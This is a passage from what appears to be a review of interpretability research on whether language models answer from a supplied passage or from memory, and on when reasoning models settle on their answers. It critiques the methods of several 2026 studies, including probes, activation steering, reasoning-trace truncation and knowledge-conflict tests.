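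The share of claims labeled parametric ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years away and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. An absurd date may make a model answer from memory even if it originally relied on the passage, so the label describes how the model reacts to the edit and is only indirect evidence of where the first answer came from.

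An early version of the test also left the passages' titles unchanged. After the researchers changed the date in the text, a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and its answer would be wrongly counted as coming from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Some answers drew on both sources for a single claim. In about a quarter of the cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave the false number from the passage, added the correct one and wrote that the passage seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as contextual, but neither label describes them well.

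Abbas and colleagues then tested whether they could identify the source without editing the passages. Comparing the probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages gave an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered it to about 0.7, and checking whether the passages supported the claim scored 0.51, which is no better than chance. The model's confidence as it wrote the number, measured by probability and entropy with the passages in place, was also no better than chance at identifying the source in five of the six models.

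The score of 0.79 also depends on the researcher knowing which number is in dispute. For Qwen2.5 7B, scoring every number in the answer instead of just the disputed one lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668.

Other methods that use a model's activations have similar limits. Brink and colleagues found that, at the first generated token, activations for contextual names were separate from those for parametric names in the middle and later layers, but each example concerned a single name. *The Attribution Blind Spot* compares a model's activations with and without the context, and its abstract states that the method does not certify which source an individual response used.

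The main obstacle for Abbas and colleagues was that their best signal measured the model's stored knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it switched to the false number for 191 of them when the passages contained it. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC for identifying the source fell to 0.65.

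## Responses that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is ordinary generated text between two special markers, and it can run to thousands of tokens. The "first token" of the response could therefore mean the first token of the trace or the first token of the answer after it, and neither is good evidence of which knowledge source the model chose.

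A reasoning trace rarely opens with the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model that was asked to "play baby Shark" when its only tool could set the volume but not play music. Its trace began "The user said 'play baby Shark.' I need to figure out", and the model concluded that it could not play the song. When the researchers steered its activations towards using a tool, the trace began with the same eleven words, but the model then set the volume to 100.

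The first token of the answer has a different problem because it can come long after the decision. By then the trace has usually named the answer, so the model only has to repeat it. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that decides whether to join a group conversation or stay silent. The probability of its decision token was close to 1 whether the reasoning was intact, corrupted or missing. Researchers therefore have to measure inside the trace to find out when a model settles on an answer.

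### When an answer becomes stable

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tasks so simple that they could score both possible answers at every token. In the standard task, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

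At each token before the verdict, the researchers computed

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no).

Each probability is that of a complete phrase stating the answer, so δ is the log-odds between two answers that the model has not yet begun to write. Decoding greedily from each point would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the rest of the same response.

Answer onset is the first token at which a program can identify the answer from the response. Stabilisation time is the earliest token before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%) and after which δ never switches to the other answer. The lead is the number of tokens from stabilisation to onset. If δ stabilises at token 26 and onset is at token 43, the lead is 17 tokens.

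The table gives averages in tokens. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with tighter control of the output format.

| Task | Answer onset | Lead | Lead in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same task, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

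The lead was positive in every task, but on the even-or-odd tasks it doesn't show much hidden decision-making. The line before the verdict already contains the word "even" or "odd", which determines the answer, but the program waits for the verdict. If the repeat kept that line, the few tokens between the two words would account for most of its lead. In the original version of the standard task, the median lead was 10 tokens, which by a rough count goes back to just after the model wrote the total. The total's last digit also determines the answer.

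In the comparison task, the answer stabilised around the fifth token on average, probably before the model had written either sum. The rough size of the numbers may be enough to compare two sums, whereas the model seems to rely more on its written working to tell whether a total is even.

The measure follows the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. The model got 10 of the 64 comparison questions wrong, and in 8 of those cases δ had stabilised on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the model gave it.

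Researchers also can't identify stabilisation until the response is finished, because its definition depends on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that could be applied during generation. It declared a decision once δ had passed 2 and kept the same sign for three tokens. On the even-or-odd tasks, the rule's predictions were right 51% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the standard version, δ changed sign more than four times per response on average. Rules tuned separately for each task did much better.

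The researchers also could not reliably control the answer using the measure. Their strongest steering moved δ by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, while the typical margin between the answers was 2.58. It changed the favoured answer at 1.6% of the positions tested, and in a small follow-up it changed none of the model's written answers.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how answers develop in much longer traces, on problems in mathematics, logic and science. Their procedure was as follows:

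1. Let the model write a complete reasoning trace, and record the answer it leads to.
2. Keep only the first few sentences of the trace and insert the marker that ends the reasoning.
3. Add the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model complete them greedily.
4. Record the answer and the probability of its first token.
5. Repeat this for every possible cut, from no reasoning at all to the full trace.

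Suppose the probabilities after successive sentences are 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.91 and 0.93. The largest rise comes at the fourth sentence, which the researchers would call the commitment boundary. In mathematics traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the increase usually came at a single sentence.

The position of the boundary varied widely between models. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers trained a probe to recognise the boundary and stopped the reasoning when the probe fired. This saved a median of 48% of the tokens on a set of mathematics problems. The probe usually fired somewhat after the boundary, so the boundary was typically in the first half of the trace.

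In many traces, the model would have given a different answer with some confidence if stopped before the boundary. GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics traces were more than twice as long when they contained such intermediate guesses (688 tokens against 306). Independent traces for the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses.

Words that suggest doubt were a poor indicator of whether the answer was still undecided. "Wait", one of the high-entropy reasoning words listed earlier, was common both before and after the boundary.

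#### The corruption test

As another check on the boundary, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they cut the trace off at the boundary and altered numbers in what remained. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the model kept its original answer 61% of the time in the first condition and 95% in the second. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

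The early part clearly matters more, but the comparison is set up in a way that favours that conclusion. When the later text was corrupted, the model still had the intact early part, which was enough to produce the answer. When the early part was corrupted, the model had no later text that might have corrected the damage. The later text also affected the answers, since altering half its numbers changed 28% of them. The paper's description of this text as having "little to no impact" fits the lighter corruption better than the heavier one.

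Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, provide further evidence that some late reasoning is unnecessary. They replaced the text of steps at which the model's internal support for the answer barely changed. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance variation.

#### Which traces the method leaves out

Scalena and colleagues analysed only traces in which reasoning had helped, excluding those where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning or where the full trace raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This filter makes sense for a study of how reasoning forms an answer, but it removes many of the cases in which the model had its answer from the start. The average boundary across all responses is therefore probably earlier than in the published figures.

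Another problem was that different answers can share a first token, as "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine" do. One model's final answer was 49, but its earlier guesses included 420 and 406, which also begin with the token "4". The researchers discarded traces with such collisions. These made up about 9% of all traces but 57% of Gemma's 90 AIME traces, which left about 39 of the 90.

Finally, forcing an answer may make a model commit to one of two options it would otherwise have kept comparing, because it has to pick one after the words "the final answer is". The method measures what the model would answer if it had to stop, which may not be a conclusion it had already reached.

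#### Whether the model or the task matters more

Scalena and colleagues concluded that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family. Li and colleagues found that the task mattered more. After each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations and checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace. The internal and written signals agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven benchmarks. For one Qwen model, agreement was 4.4% on a set of planning problems and 89.7% on a broad knowledge test, while differences among the four main models were not statistically significant.

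The studies measured different things, so their conclusions can both be right. Scalena and colleagues tracked the answer the model eventually gave, while Li and colleagues tracked the correct answer. If a model never comes close to the correct answer, internally or in writing, Li and colleagues' method counts every step as agreement. Its score therefore depends partly on how often the model fails at the task and partly on when it decides.

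### Early and late decisions

A model might also settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for this in two models that had to choose whether to call a tool. A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped early in the reasoning, at about the 5% point, and was nearly perfect by the end.

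The researchers then built a steering direction from those early activations. At the strongest settings, it reversed the model's choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the choice was being changed. A steering direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices. When steering made a model call a tool, the trace often contained invented justifications, as in the "baby Shark" example.

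This shows that the direction can influence the choice, but not that the early activations had already determined it. The researchers kept adding the direction while the model read the prompt and wrote its response, so the direction could have changed the decision at any point in the reasoning. A better test would change only the activations before the reasoning trace.

#### The car wash question

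In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 responses, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. Letting the model reason first made little difference.

To look for the decision before the model stated it, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 for activations from unrelated prompts.

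That is some evidence of a leaning towards walking, but the paper's title claims more than its data support. The main measurement comes just before the recommendation, after any reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking, and the increase from there was not statistically significant.

The oracle also answered "walk" for 5 of the 6 responses that ended by recommending driving. If its readings are right, the model had a default it could still overcome rather than a commitment. But the readings depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. Even when the activations included the recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, but in 11 when asked to choose between walking and driving.

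#### A decision that appears at the end

Mendi and Bent found the opposite pattern with the same Qwen3-8B model. The model read part of a conversation and decided whether to intervene, for example because the group had accepted a wrong deadline. Before the reasoning began, a probe on the model's activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning trace, then reached 0.976 at the end.

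The researchers note that the jump may exaggerate how suddenly the model decided, because a probe at the end of a trace can detect a conclusion the model has just written. They also found a modest early signal when they used full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

Another of their experiments suggests that the content of the first half of the reasoning had some influence on the decision, even though a probe could not yet read the decision from it. Cutting the trace halfway changed many decisions, and replacing the missing reasoning with filler text of the same length changed even more, because disrupting the format of the reasoning pushed the model towards intervening almost every time. After they controlled for that effect, keeping the original first half still moved decisions towards those the model made with its full reasoning.

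#### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. The decision to call a tool often depends on facts that are plain from the prompt, such as whether any available tool fits the request. Judging when to interrupt a conversation is harder, and Qwen3-8B did it poorly even with reasoning. If the same prompt leads to "speak" after one sampled reasoning trace and "stay silent" after another, no probe can reliably predict the decision before the trace exists.

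A probe's AUROC of 0.95 before reasoning would be less impressive if a classifier could score 0.90 from the words of the prompt alone. Mendi and Bent made that comparison, but in their main results Esakkiraja and colleagues compare the probe only with the model's eventual choice. Without the prompt comparison, a high score may mean that the prompt makes the decision easy to predict, whether or not the model has already made it.

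Training can also change when a model decides. When Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the words alone. The timing depends on the task, the training and whether the model reasons at all, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about when the same model decides in another.

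### Recalling facts by reasoning

Even knowing exactly when a model settles on an answer would not identify the answer's source. Suppose a model that has read the false passage about Wallace settles on his name in the third sentence of its trace. It might have copied the name from the passage or guessed it from what it learned about his work in training, and the point of decision would be the same either way.

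Reasoning also complicates the standard conflict test, because a memory answer recorded without reasoning may differ from what the model would recall with reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in three models whose reasoning they could switch on or off. Most of their factual questions required only a single fact.

The models answered more questions correctly with reasoning, and the gap often widened when they had up to 100 attempts at each question and needed only one to be right. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions solved. The gain was no larger on questions that needed several steps, although there were few of those. These results agree with what Calderon and colleagues found, described earlier, that models without reasoning often fail to recall facts they have stored.

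#### Filler text and related facts

Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the change to reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. On the first set, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

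The content of the reasoning also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers took the facts from this reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model again answered "Birendra", but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, such facts helped considerably more than filler.

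A model can also recall false facts and then rely on them. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

#### Consequences for conflict tests

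The Nepal question shows how a conflict test could misidentify the source of an answer. Suppose a researcher records "Jitari Malla" as the memory answer, then supplies a passage that names Gyanendra as the tenth king. If the model reasons and answers "Birendra", the answer would match neither memory nor context in the test, although the model recalled it from memory. If the passage correctly names Birendra, the same answer would count as context, even though the model could have produced it without the passage.

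A fairer baseline would let the model reason both with and without the passage. It would also use several samples, because different traces can recall different facts. This would show which answers the model can reach from memory and how often it reaches each one.

The model can also copy from its own reasoning trace. Once it has written "Birendra" there, it can repeat the name in its answer, whether the name first came from memory or from a passage. As with the claim about Wallace's birthplace, deleting the passage but keeping the text already written would hide the passage's influence, so the model has to reason again from the start without the passage.

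### Conflicts within reasoning

Memory can also affect how well a model reasons about a passage even when it doesn't supply the answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason* with introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They wrote 12 questions for each introduction, then made ten versions of it with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. They preserved relations within the text. For example, the parts of a total still added up.

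On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had the largest reported drop, 15.7 percentage points, on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or dates. But when models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the correct answer from the original article. They seem to have benefited from familiar material without simply reciting what they remembered.

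Familiarity may have helped with reading as much as with reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell by 7.0 points both on the reasoning questions and on questions whose answers were stated outright in the text. Invented names may just be harder to keep track of. Models seldom gave the original answers, which is unsurprising because the replacements removed most of the names that would have prompted them. The study shows that memory can influence an answer that matches the context, but it is a weak test of what happens when a familiar name appears next to a false claim.

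Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, looked for conflicts inside the models' reasoning traces. They gave about 7,500 examples to three models that accept both images and text. Each example had one type of conflict: image against text, image against memory, or text against memory. An automated annotator marked the parts of each trace where the model relied on incompatible information. These parts appeared in 78% to 90% of the traces, depending on the model, but made up only 4% to 7% of the tokens on average.

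The researchers trained a probe to label each token as one of the three types of conflict or as no conflict. In the results they show in detail, it correctly labeled 88.7% of the tokens without a conflict but missed 46.6% of those with one. When it did detect a conflict between text and memory, it almost always identified the type correctly. By combining the labels over a whole trace, the researchers identified every text-memory example in two of the models.

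The study's design may partly explain those perfect scores. Each example had only one type of conflict, so the probe could have learned to recognise the kind of example, such as whether the question depended on the image. The labels also identify only which sources disagree, not which one the model favours, so a token labelled "text against memory" could come from a trace that is about to follow either source. However, Tang and colleagues report that steering a model further towards the source it already favoured was much easier than steering it towards the other.

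None of the studies described here tracks the probabilities of a context answer and a memory answer through a written reasoning trace, although the methods for doing so exist. A researcher could supply the passage about Wallace, cut the trace after each sentence as Scalena and colleagues did, and record the log-odds of "Wallace" against "Darwin" at every cut. Repeating the cuts with the passage deleted but the trace intact would show when the trace alone was enough to produce the answer. If the log-odds shifted towards "Wallace" just after the model quoted the passage, the researcher could change the name in that quotation and see whether the answer changed too.
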